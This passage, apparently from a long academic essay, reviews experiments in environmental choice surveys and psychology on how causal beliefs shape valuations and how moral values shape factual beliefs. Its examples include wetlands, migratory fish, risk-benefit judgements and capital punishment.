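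To see how both results could be true, suppose people who saw the shorter list would pay $10 per species, or $100 for a package that saves ten. People who saw the longer list would pay $6.60 per species, or $66 for the ten. If the package is still worth $100 to them, they must be paying the other $34 for the cause.

One explanation is that people who saw the shorter list treated the number of species as a sign of something else they cared about, such as how much habitat would survive. When the survey included this information directly, people no longer had to infer it from the number of species. Some students in the rocketship experiment also reasoned from effect to cause in this way. The inference is more sensible here because a policy that saves species probably does so by protecting their habitat.

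The 34 per cent fall is weaker evidence than it appears, because Blamey and colleagues found no significant difference in the estimated weights. A price is the ratio of two weights, so small chance movements in both could account for part of the fall. The value of the package did not differ significantly either, but this does not prove that it stayed the same.

Attention could also explain the result. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that when options have many features, attention and salience can make the effects measured in an experiment differ from those in real life. A longer list may leave people with less attention for endangered species, whatever the extra item is. An experimenter could check this by adding something unrelated to species, such as a visitor centre. The price of a species should fall about as much as before if attention is responsible,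 but stay the same if causal beliefs are. In the second case, the value of the package should also rise by whatever the visitor centre is worth.

### Whether beliefs or ends moved

In *Choice Experiments*, a report for Australia's Environmental Economics Research Hub, Gibson and Burton (2009) argue that people use the listed features to predict a broader outcome, such as the health of a river, and value that outcome rather than the features directly. The weight on each feature then reflects both how much a person values the outcome and how much she thinks the feature contributes to it.

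One example is a policy that would increase the area of native vegetation, increase the number of plant species and reduce the loss of threatened species. Frank, who studies economics and knows nothing about forests, gives equal weight to all three. Bella, who studies ecology, looks only at the area of vegetation, because she expects the other two to follow from it. A researcher might conclude that they want different things, although both want to conserve biodiversity.

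*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, a working paper, illustrates a common way of analysing people like Bella, which is to allow for respondents who ignore some features. In both of its case studies on marine resources, this changed the estimates of willingness to pay. But it would be a mistake to infer that Bella is indifferent to threatened species. She ignores the figures because she thinks she already knows what they will be. (She would do better to read them, since a survey designer may have made them vary independently of the vegetation.)

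Choices alone can't separate the beliefs behind a weight from the ends behind it, just as they couldn't separate the Federal Reserve's beliefs about growth from its utilities. Comparing two versions of a survey can therefore show that people's tradeoffs depend on how the survey describes causes and effects, but not whether the description changed their beliefs or their ends. Even a weight of zero is ambiguous, because opposing effects may cancel out. Gibson and Burton describe someone who cares about both a river's ecology and fishing. Removing non-native fish would improve the ecology but spoil the fishing, so she might seem indifferent to a change that matters to her in two ways.

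Gibson and Burton also review experiments that varied the information people received. In one, people divided money among a rabbit, a monkey and a rat. When they learned that the rat was endangered but could be saved, they gave $21.60 to the rat, $4.86 to the monkey and $3.37 to the rabbit. This fits the weight claim, since they gave most to the animal whose survival their money could affect. In a survey about a wetland in Kentucky, people who read about substitutes for the wetland offered less for it, much as the woman should after hearing about the nest boxes. But someone who values wetlands for their own sake might also offer less for one if she could have another instead.

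In a third study, on the harlequin duck, extra information changed what economics students would pay to protect it but not what wildlife students would pay, presumably because the wildlife students already knew the facts. Gibson and Burton list several other studies in which more information made no difference. In one of these, the researchers suggested that people had already heard the arguments in a local debate, but they hadn't measured what people knew. Such null results may mean only that the information didn't change anyone's beliefs.

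Gibson and Burton propose measuring beliefs separately from values. People would first score the state of a marine ecosystem from 0 to 100 under various combinations of features, without considering costs. They would then choose between options with different features and prices. New information that changes only the scores has changed people's beliefs, while information that changes only the amount they will pay per point has changed how much they value the state of the ecosystem. Gibson and Burton expect experts and the public to differ mainly in their scores. They worry that people would have to score too many combinations, and that errors in the scores would distort the results.

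The scores might also mix beliefs with preferences. A woman who loves fish may give a sea full of fish a high score for "quality" because she likes it. Asking her to predict something she can count, such as the number of breeding birds, would reduce this problem. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* similarly separates prediction from valuation for individual decisions. The decision maker identifies her own objectives, then builds one model to predict how well each option would meet them and another to value the results.

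### Guessing what a survey leaves out

Johnston, Schultz and colleagues (2013), in *Stated Preferences for Intermediate versus Final Ecosystem Services*, worked out what people assume about a feature that a survey doesn't mention. Dams had cut migratory fish off from their spawning grounds in Rhode Island's Pawtuxet watershed. In 2008 the researchers sent two versions of a survey about restoring the fish, each to a different 600 households, and received 522 usable replies.

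Both versions described each plan by the amount of habitat it would open up, the chance that the fish run would still exist in 50 years, the numbers of other fish and wildlife, public access and cost. Only one version gave a score out of 100 for the river's overall ecological condition. If people who don't see this score guess it from the other features, then for each of those features

price without the score = price with the score + g × price of one point of condition,

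where g is the number of points of condition they expect from one more unit of the feature.

An extra percentage point in the fish run's chance of survival was worth $0.41 a year to people who saw the condition score and $0.77 to those who didn't. A point of condition was worth $1.21. These figures imply that g is (0.77 − 0.41) / 1.21, or about 0.3, so people who didn't see the score chose as if a ten-point rise in survival also raised condition by about three points. None of the other prices differed significantly between the two groups. Johnston and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether people made this guess or only behaved as if they did.

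They also conclude that people who didn't see the score guessed it badly, but the comparison doesn't show this. By their calculation, these people assumed the score would be about 26 if nothing was done and 38 under a typical plan. The version with scores gave 65 for no action and between 70 and 80 for the plans. Choices reveal only differences between options, so if people had assumed 40 more points for every option, including no action, they would have chosen in exactly the same way. The improvement people seem to have assumed was about 12 points, which is within the range of 5 to 15 that the other version offered.

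The link they inferred was also not entirely causal. The condition score averages eight measures, including the percentage of fish that are migratory, so restoring migratory fish improves the score partly by definition.

In a later article, *Biophysical causality and environmental preference elicitation*, Johnston, Schultz and colleagues (2017) show that describing a step towards an outcome can give the same valuations as describing the outcome itself only if people correctly predict the link between them. Their surveys on migratory fish in Rhode Island tested this with mixed results, but the valuations generally didn't match.

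In the survey with condition scores, residents would pay for a better score even with the fish, wildlife and access held fixed, although the score was so unfamiliar that the survey took a page to explain it. They may already have cared about a river's condition apart from its fish. But the survey showed the two varying independently, which may have led them to believe that the two could be separated. Nobody had asked them about this tradeoff before the survey, so the result fits both the feature claim and the view that people form such preferences when asked.

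People don't always fill in missing information the way a theory predicts. Economists often assume that shoppers take a product without a quality label to be of the lowest quality, because a producer with something better would advertise it. Edenbrandt and Häsler (2025), in *Unravelling theory in choice analysis*, tested this with 1,987 people in the UK. Quality made less difference to people's choices when only the better products carried a label than when the lowest-quality products carried one too. This suggests that some people assumed unlabelled products were better than the lowest quality.

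Edenbrandt and Häsler also compared an older survey style, which describes every level of quality in words, with a newer one, which puts logos on the better products and leaves the others blank. Average willingness to pay was higher with the newer style. Presentation can therefore change measured tradeoffs even when the causal description stays the same, so researchers testing the effect of a causal description need to keep the presentation as similar as possible.

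### Listing only final outcomes

To avoid guesswork, Johnston and colleagues recommend describing options by their final outcomes, meaning those that people value directly. By their test, an outcome is final if someone would pay for more of it with all other outcomes held constant. This test resembles von Wright's definition of preference and sorts features much as Keeney's distinction between means and fundamental objectives does. For example, one mussel species in Rhode Island depends on migratory fish to carry its larvae. The public doesn't value the mussel directly, so a survey that reports the river's overall condition doesn't need to mention it.

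A single list of final outcomes may not suit everyone. Clear water may be a final outcome for someone with a house on the shore but only a means to better fishing for an angler. Scientists also can't always predict the final outcomes, which is one reason surveys describe intermediate steps instead. Blamey and colleagues suggested other remedies: leaving out the cause, telling people that the features are unrelated, combining linked features into one, or removing combinations that make no sense. Gibson and Burton point out that each can conflict with the design needed to estimate the weights.

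Kragt (2013), in *Evidence-based Research in Environmental Choice Experiments*, reviewed 65 papers and found that researchers often say little about how they chose features. Thirty-eight papers mentioned focus groups and eight described working closely with scientists, but 17 didn't explain the choice at all. Common features included healthy riverside vegetation, fish populations and the area of land under a management contract. People may well value the area under contract only for what they think the management will achieve, in which case the price they put on it depends heavily on those beliefs.

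### Overweighting an indirect measure

If people used their causal beliefs accurately, they would give an indirect measure only as much weight as its link to the outcome they care about justifies. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) tested this with choices about controlling pollution. Each participant first weighed the cost of control against the illness the pollution would cause, then against the level of emissions, an indirect measure of that illness. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory allows, and the excess was large.

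Suppose a participant considers reducing cases of illness from 100 to zero twice as important as the difference in cost between the most and least expensive programmes. She believes that cutting emissions from their highest to their lowest level would reduce the expected number of cases from 80 to 20. If every case matters equally to her, the emissions cut should be 60 per cent as important as eliminating all 100 cases, or 1.2 times as important as the cost difference. If she rates the emissions cut twice as important as the cost difference, she is giving emissions two thirds too much weight.

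Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations for the weight people give to emissions. People might rely on their best guess about how much illness the emissions would cause, on the worst case, or on a general attitude such as "health matters more than money". The results strongly favoured the general attitude. Someone who relies on that attitude would give emissions the same weight whether they caused a lot of illness or very little, contrary to what the weight claim predicts.

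Some of the excess weight might be reasonable if participants also thought that emissions damage forests or spoil the view. But Meder and Hagmayer's students made the opposite error, giving a substance too little credit for activating a second gene through the first. The students were estimating quantities they had seen in a hundred rounds of practice, whereas Fischer's participants were judging the importance of familiar concerns, where a general attitude comes to mind more easily.

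### Saying that one values something

A person's stated liking for a feature can differ from how well that feature predicts her liking for particular things. *How Do People Translate their Experiences into Abstract Attribute Preferences?* (Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood, 2019) calls the first a summarized preference and the second a functional preference. For example, a woman may say that intelligence matters a great deal to her in a partner and yet like intelligent men no more than other men.

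Eastwick and colleagues reviewed earlier research in which the correlation between the two kinds of preference was about 0.20 when people judged photographs or descriptions of others. When people met face to face, the correlation was below 0.05 and not reliably different from zero. Eastwick and colleagues suspected that real encounters contain too much information for people to notice what drives their own reactions.

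The researchers tested this with imaginary dates who had varying amounts of a made-up trait called Melb. Participants gained 10 points from some dates and lost 10 from others. The researchers controlled how strongly Melb was correlated with gaining points, then asked participants how much they valued Melb in a partner. When the dates differed only in Melb, the answers closely followed this correlation. When the dates also had a second trait, the answers followed it less closely, and participants said they valued Melb more if it was common among the dates, even when it was no better at predicting points.

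Melb's value was derived, because it was worth having only when it went with points, but participants didn't have to believe that it caused the points. The experiment suggests that people can form an accurate derived value in a simple setting but may confuse how useful a feature is with how often they encounter it. If a survey asked the woman to rate the importance of wetlands, she might rate them highly just because most of the nature reserves she has visited had them. Choice experiments partly avoid this problem, because researchers infer weights from choices between whole options instead of asking people how much each feature matters.

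## Evidence that values shape causal beliefs and that means become ends

People who love wetlands may come to believe that birds need them, so a match between values and causal beliefs doesn't show which came first. To find out, researchers have to change one and see whether the other changes too.

### One feeling behind two judgements

People who rate a technology as risky usually rate it as less beneficial too. Yet among technologies in use, the riskier ones should be more beneficial, if anything, because governments tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) propose that people base both ratings on their overall good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic.

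In one study, 219 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read about only the risks or only the benefits, and rated both again. Among students who read that nuclear power has a good safety record, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits.

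Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. A student's rating of the feature she had read about moved in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, her other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same 31 per cent and moved the opposite way 23 per cent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 American and British adults. They found the same overall pattern, with one exception:

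| What people read | Rating of the other feature | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

If both ratings came from a single feeling, people who read that the benefit was low should have rated the risk higher, but they did not. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may arouse stronger feelings than missing benefits do, or that people know useless technologies are rarely dangerous. They also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings are the cause. A person who takes "beneficial to society" to mean benefits minus harms would raise her rating on learning that the harms are small, whatever she felt.

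Another experiment by Finucane and colleagues makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. Students in Australia rated 23 technologies and activities, either without time pressure or with about five seconds for each. For the typical item, the correlation across students between rated risk and rated benefit was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. Weighing harms against benefits takes time, so students in a hurry should have done less of it.

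This effect could distort the results of the nest-box experiment. Suppose a woman values a restored wetland at 10 for itself, 50 for the birds it would bring and 20 for preventing floods. News that nest boxes would bring just as many birds should lower her offer from 80 to 30. But if the news also makes her think less of wetlands, and she halves her estimate of how much flooding they prevent, her offer falls to 20. An experimenter who assumes that only her belief about birds has changed will conclude that birds accounted for 60 of the original 80, instead of 50. He could catch the mistake by asking her about floods before and after the news.

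### Moral views and expected results

Liu and Ditto (2013) argue in *What Dilemma?* that when a principle conflicts with the results of following it, people often resolve the conflict by changing what they believe about the results. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, the two psychologists surveyed 1,567 visitors to a website about morality. The survey covered capital punishment, forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and the promotion of condoms in sex education. Respondents rated how wrong they thought each practice was even if it achieved its aims, then estimated its costs and benefits.

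The more strongly people felt that condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were and the more likely they were to think that promoting them encourages teenagers to have sex. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes the correlations across the four issues as moderate to strong. The link was stronger among conservatives, but the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* notes that the difference was modest and that liberals showed the link too.

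The phrase "even if it achieved its aims" works only if people accept the supposition, and Ryazanov and colleagues found that they often don't. Someone who is certain that condoms fail may call condom education wrong for that reason, even when asked to suppose that it succeeds. The correlations could then come from beliefs about effectiveness influencing moral ratings.

Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment, which Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Participants gave their moral and factual views on capital punishment before and after reading an essay for or against it. Both essays contained only arguments from principle and did not mention deterrence or wrongful executions. People who read the essay against capital punishment came to see it as more immoral, and also as less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent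 people. Those who read the essay in favour shifted the other way in both their moral and factual views.

Because the essays contained no facts about results, this is much better evidence than the survey that moral views can change factual beliefs. But the same people answered twice, and some may have adjusted their second answers to appear consistent. A reader impressed by an opponent of capital punishment might also start to trust what she remembers other opponents saying about deterrence. Her factual beliefs would then have changed because she trusted a different side, not because her values had changed.

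Whether executions are wrong and whether they prevent murders are separate questions. Someone who thinks executions are wrong and don't prevent murders never has to decide how many murders an execution would have to prevent before she accepted it. An interviewer would find that she has no tradeoff between executions and murders, and that she thinks the country can abolish executions without any increase in murder. Her preferences seem to match her beliefs in the way the feature claim predicts, but her moral view may have produced her belief that executions don't prevent murders.

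Barron, Becker and Huck (2021), in *Motivated political reasoning*, looked for the same influence without giving participants any arguments. In January 2020 they asked a representative sample of 1,500 Americans about six political topics, using pairs of factual and value statements such as "Animals feel less pain than humans" and "It is wrong to eat animals". Some participants judged how likely the factual statements were to be true without seeing the value statements. Others did so after saying how much they agreed with the value statements.

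The two groups held almost identical beliefs on average. But among people who considered the value statements first, those on the left and those on the right each moved towards their preferred party's average belief. This shift was nearly as large as the original gap between left and right. It might reflect party loyalty more than the values themselves, since thinking about a political dispute reminds people which side they are on.

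Barron and colleagues also tested whether money would distort beliefs. Some participants saw a request to donate to charities on the same screen as the questions, so they could have excused themselves from giving by deciding, for example, that animals feel little pain. Their beliefs didn't change. This counts against the idea that people believe whatever is convenient, and suggests that values shape beliefs only when they matter to people more than a small donation does.

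### Denying that there is a tradeoff

Some people refuse to trade certain things at any price. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these protected values in 1997, and proposed that they come from rules against certain actions. A person who thinks it wrong to destroy an ancient forest may object as strongly to destroying a small one as a large one, because both break the same rule.

Baron and Spranca asked people about a range of actions and found that those who resisted a tradeoff also tended to deny that it was necessary. For example, someone asked how many jobs would justify felling a forest might reply that saving the forest would create more jobs than felling it. That person is treating "forest" and "jobs" as a single feature that goes up or down as a whole.

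In a choice experiment, she might seem not to care about jobs when she actually doesn't believe the job figures, much as Bella, the ecology student, seemed not to care about threatened species. The researcher could ask her how many jobs she expects each plan to bring. If her forecast changes as soon as he assures her that nobody will fell the forest, she probably made the first forecast to avoid choosing between jobs and the forest.

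### What a causal claim reveals about the speaker

Values can also influence causal descriptions without making anyone believe something false. For example, a speaker could say that living in a neighbourhood with many families increases bicycle purchases, or that living in an *affluent* neighbourhood with many families does. *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value* (2024) uses this example to argue that the level of detail in a causal claim depends on both the data and what the speaker cares about.

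Suppose families in affluent neighbourhoods buy 12 bicycles a year for every 10 that other families buy. A bicycle maker making a rough forecast can ignore the difference, but a campaigner against inequality may think it worth mentioning. A listener who knows the figures and hears a claim that mentions affluence can infer that affluence matters to the speaker. If the listener instead knows that the speaker has no interest in affluence, he can infer that the difference in purchases must be large. Four experiments with 1,323 people supported the prediction that listeners can infer any one of the data, the speaker's values and the claim's level of detail from the other two.

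People who draw these inferences evidently expect values to determine which features a speaker separates. If they are right, a campaigner will tend both to care about affluence and to represent it separately, even if she has never thought about who could change it. Aronowitz goes further and treats the way a person divides up the world as part of what she values. The experimental results can be explained without that claim, because a person can leave out a distinction to save effort.

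Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Values Reveal the Causality Implicit in Verb Meaning*, studied how people choose between two possible causes of an event. They gave 459 people unfinished sentences such as "Bob coerced Amy because" and asked whether the next word would be "he" or "she". A separate questionnaire measured how much each person cared about loyalty, authority and purity, which psychologists call binding values because they hold groups together.

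For verbs of harm and force, participants chose the victim 39 per cent of the time. The odds of choosing the victim were 1.5 times as high for each additional point on the binding values scale, which would raise a 39 per cent chance to about 49 per cent. In two further samples, the odds were 1.64 and 1.25 times as high per point. For neutral verbs, such as "congratulated", the relation was weaker and not statistically significant.

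Someone's choice of pronoun doesn't always reveal a belief about causes. A person who chooses "she" to continue "Bob killed Amy because" may be about to give Bob's motive, while thinking him wholly to blame. But Niemi and colleagues also asked directly about counterfactuals, including whether someone else would have coerced Amy if Bob hadn't. People with stronger binding values were more inclined to say yes. They were also more inclined to say that the victim had let the event happen, though they showed a similar tendency for neutral events. So at least some of the difference is in what people think would have happened, not only in which cause they choose to mention.

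These results are correlations, so they can't show that the values came first. A person who grows up believing that people bring trouble on themselves may come to value obedience as a result. Liu and colleagues describe an older experiment by Mark Alicke that is more informative because he varied the moral facts himself. In Alicke's story, a young man causes a traffic accident while rushing home to hide something from his parents. Participants judged him more responsible for causing the accident if he was hiding cocaine than if it was their anniversary present. Hiding cocaine made him seem worse but didn't change how the accident happened.

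### Means that keep their value

The weight claim also has trouble explaining why some means stay attractive after they stop serving their original purpose. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described a man who first went to sea to earn a living and still longed for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. If he had valued sailing only for the wages, the longing should have ended when he stopped needing them.

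Christopher Hsee and colleagues produced a small version of this in the laboratory in 2003. They offered people a choice between a six-minute task and a seven-minute task. In one group, the short task earned vanilla ice cream and the long one earned pistachio, and most people chose the short task. In another group, the short task earned 60 points, which could be exchanged for vanilla, and the long one earned 100 points, which could be exchanged for pistachio. Most of this group chose the long task, although most people said they preferred vanilla.

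Both groups knew which ice cream each task would earn them. Adding points should have made no difference if people valued them only for what they could buy. Hsee and colleagues called the effect medium maximization because people try to get as much as possible of the medium between their effort and the reward.

The points were new, so participants can't have been slow to notice that they had lost their use. But more money or more marks usually bring something better in everyday life, so participants may have valued a larger number of points out of habit, without checking whether it was better here. Or they may have inferred that pistachio must be the better prize because it required more points. Neither explanation requires points to have become an end. A clearer test would let people exchange their points, then close the shop for good and offer them a few more minutes of work for extra points.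 Anyone who accepted without enjoying the work would be valuing points that could buy nothing.

### New information or a new end

Philosophers who study preference change ask whether new information can explain all of it. A preference is fundamental if it doesn't rest on another preference together with a belief. In Savage's theory, an act can become more attractive because a person revises her probabilities or because she changes the utility she gives to the outcomes. Only a change in those utilities would be fundamental. Some economists have doubted that such changes occur, or have left them out of their models.

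Choices often fit both explanations. The woman who values thriving birds at 100 and the wetland itself at 10 should cut her offer from 60 to 10 once she accepts that the nest boxes work. If she offers 40 instead, she may have come to value the wetland itself at 40, which would be a fundamental change. Or she may doubt the trial and think the wetland would still add 0.3 to the birds' chance of thriving, which would also make her offer 10 + 100 × 0.3 = 40. The experimenter needs to ask her how much she thinks the wetland adds to that chance before concluding that her ends have changed.

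The sailor is a harder case because he may not have acquired a new end. He might have loved the sea from his first voyage and discovered this only when he no longer needed the wages. Or years at sea might have taught him that he enjoys sailing, which would be new information about himself. Lorell's account of values as hidden causes of reward allows for such discoveries. But if every change of preference counts as a discovery about oneself, no evidence could show that someone had acquired a new end.

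A defender of the weight claim can also reply that such cases only reflect a lag. Like the habits that survive devaluation, an old value may persist until experience corrects it. Suppose the woman has a stored value of 60 for wetlands, though she would now judge them to be worth only 10, and each visit to a wetland corrects a tenth of the remaining error. The stored value would be about 34 after seven visits and about 16 after twenty. If it were still 60 after twenty visits, this kind of lag would be a poor explanation.

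She might also keep the old value because she never consults her beliefs. To test this, an experimenter could remind her, just before she chooses, that the boxes do everything for the birds that the wetland did. If she had merely recalled the old value, it should then fall. If it doesn't, and she will also pay for an unfamiliar pump because it would keep the wetland full, she is treating the wetland as an end. Calling this a stored value would make little difference, because she now uses it to work out the value of other things.

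Even then, the weight claim could be true of most means most of the time. The sailor may have had a separate preference for the sea for years, while his need to earn a living hid it. His case therefore doesn't clearly support the feature claim, even though the preference became visible once he could have money without sailing.

### Experiments that can separate the two directions

Following the same people for years would be better than surveying them once, but a third influence, such as a change of friends, might alter both their values and their beliefs. The strongest design is to randomly assign people to a change in one and measure the other. Hagmayer and Meder did this by giving students different causal beliefs and the same results to learn from. Liu and Ditto used essays to change people's values and then measured their beliefs.

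An experimenter could run both tests on wetlands. One group would read about the nest-box trial, a second would read an essay on the worth of wetlands that contains no facts about their effects, and a third would read neither. Some people in each group would say only what they would pay, and the rest would only forecast bird numbers, so that nobody could adjust one answer to suit the other. Beliefs have influenced values if people who read about the trial offer less than the group that read neither, and values have influenced beliefs if people who read the essay predict more birds than that group does.

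The forecasts should include flooding, which neither text mentions. If readers of the trial also expect less protection from floods, some of the fall in their offers comes from a general loss of enthusiasm. The experimenter could also pay people for accurate forecasts about a real site and check the forecasts a year later. People who predict more birds only to show support for wetlands would then have a reason to answer honestly. Those whose beliefs had really changed would still predict more birds, and would lose money if they were wrong.
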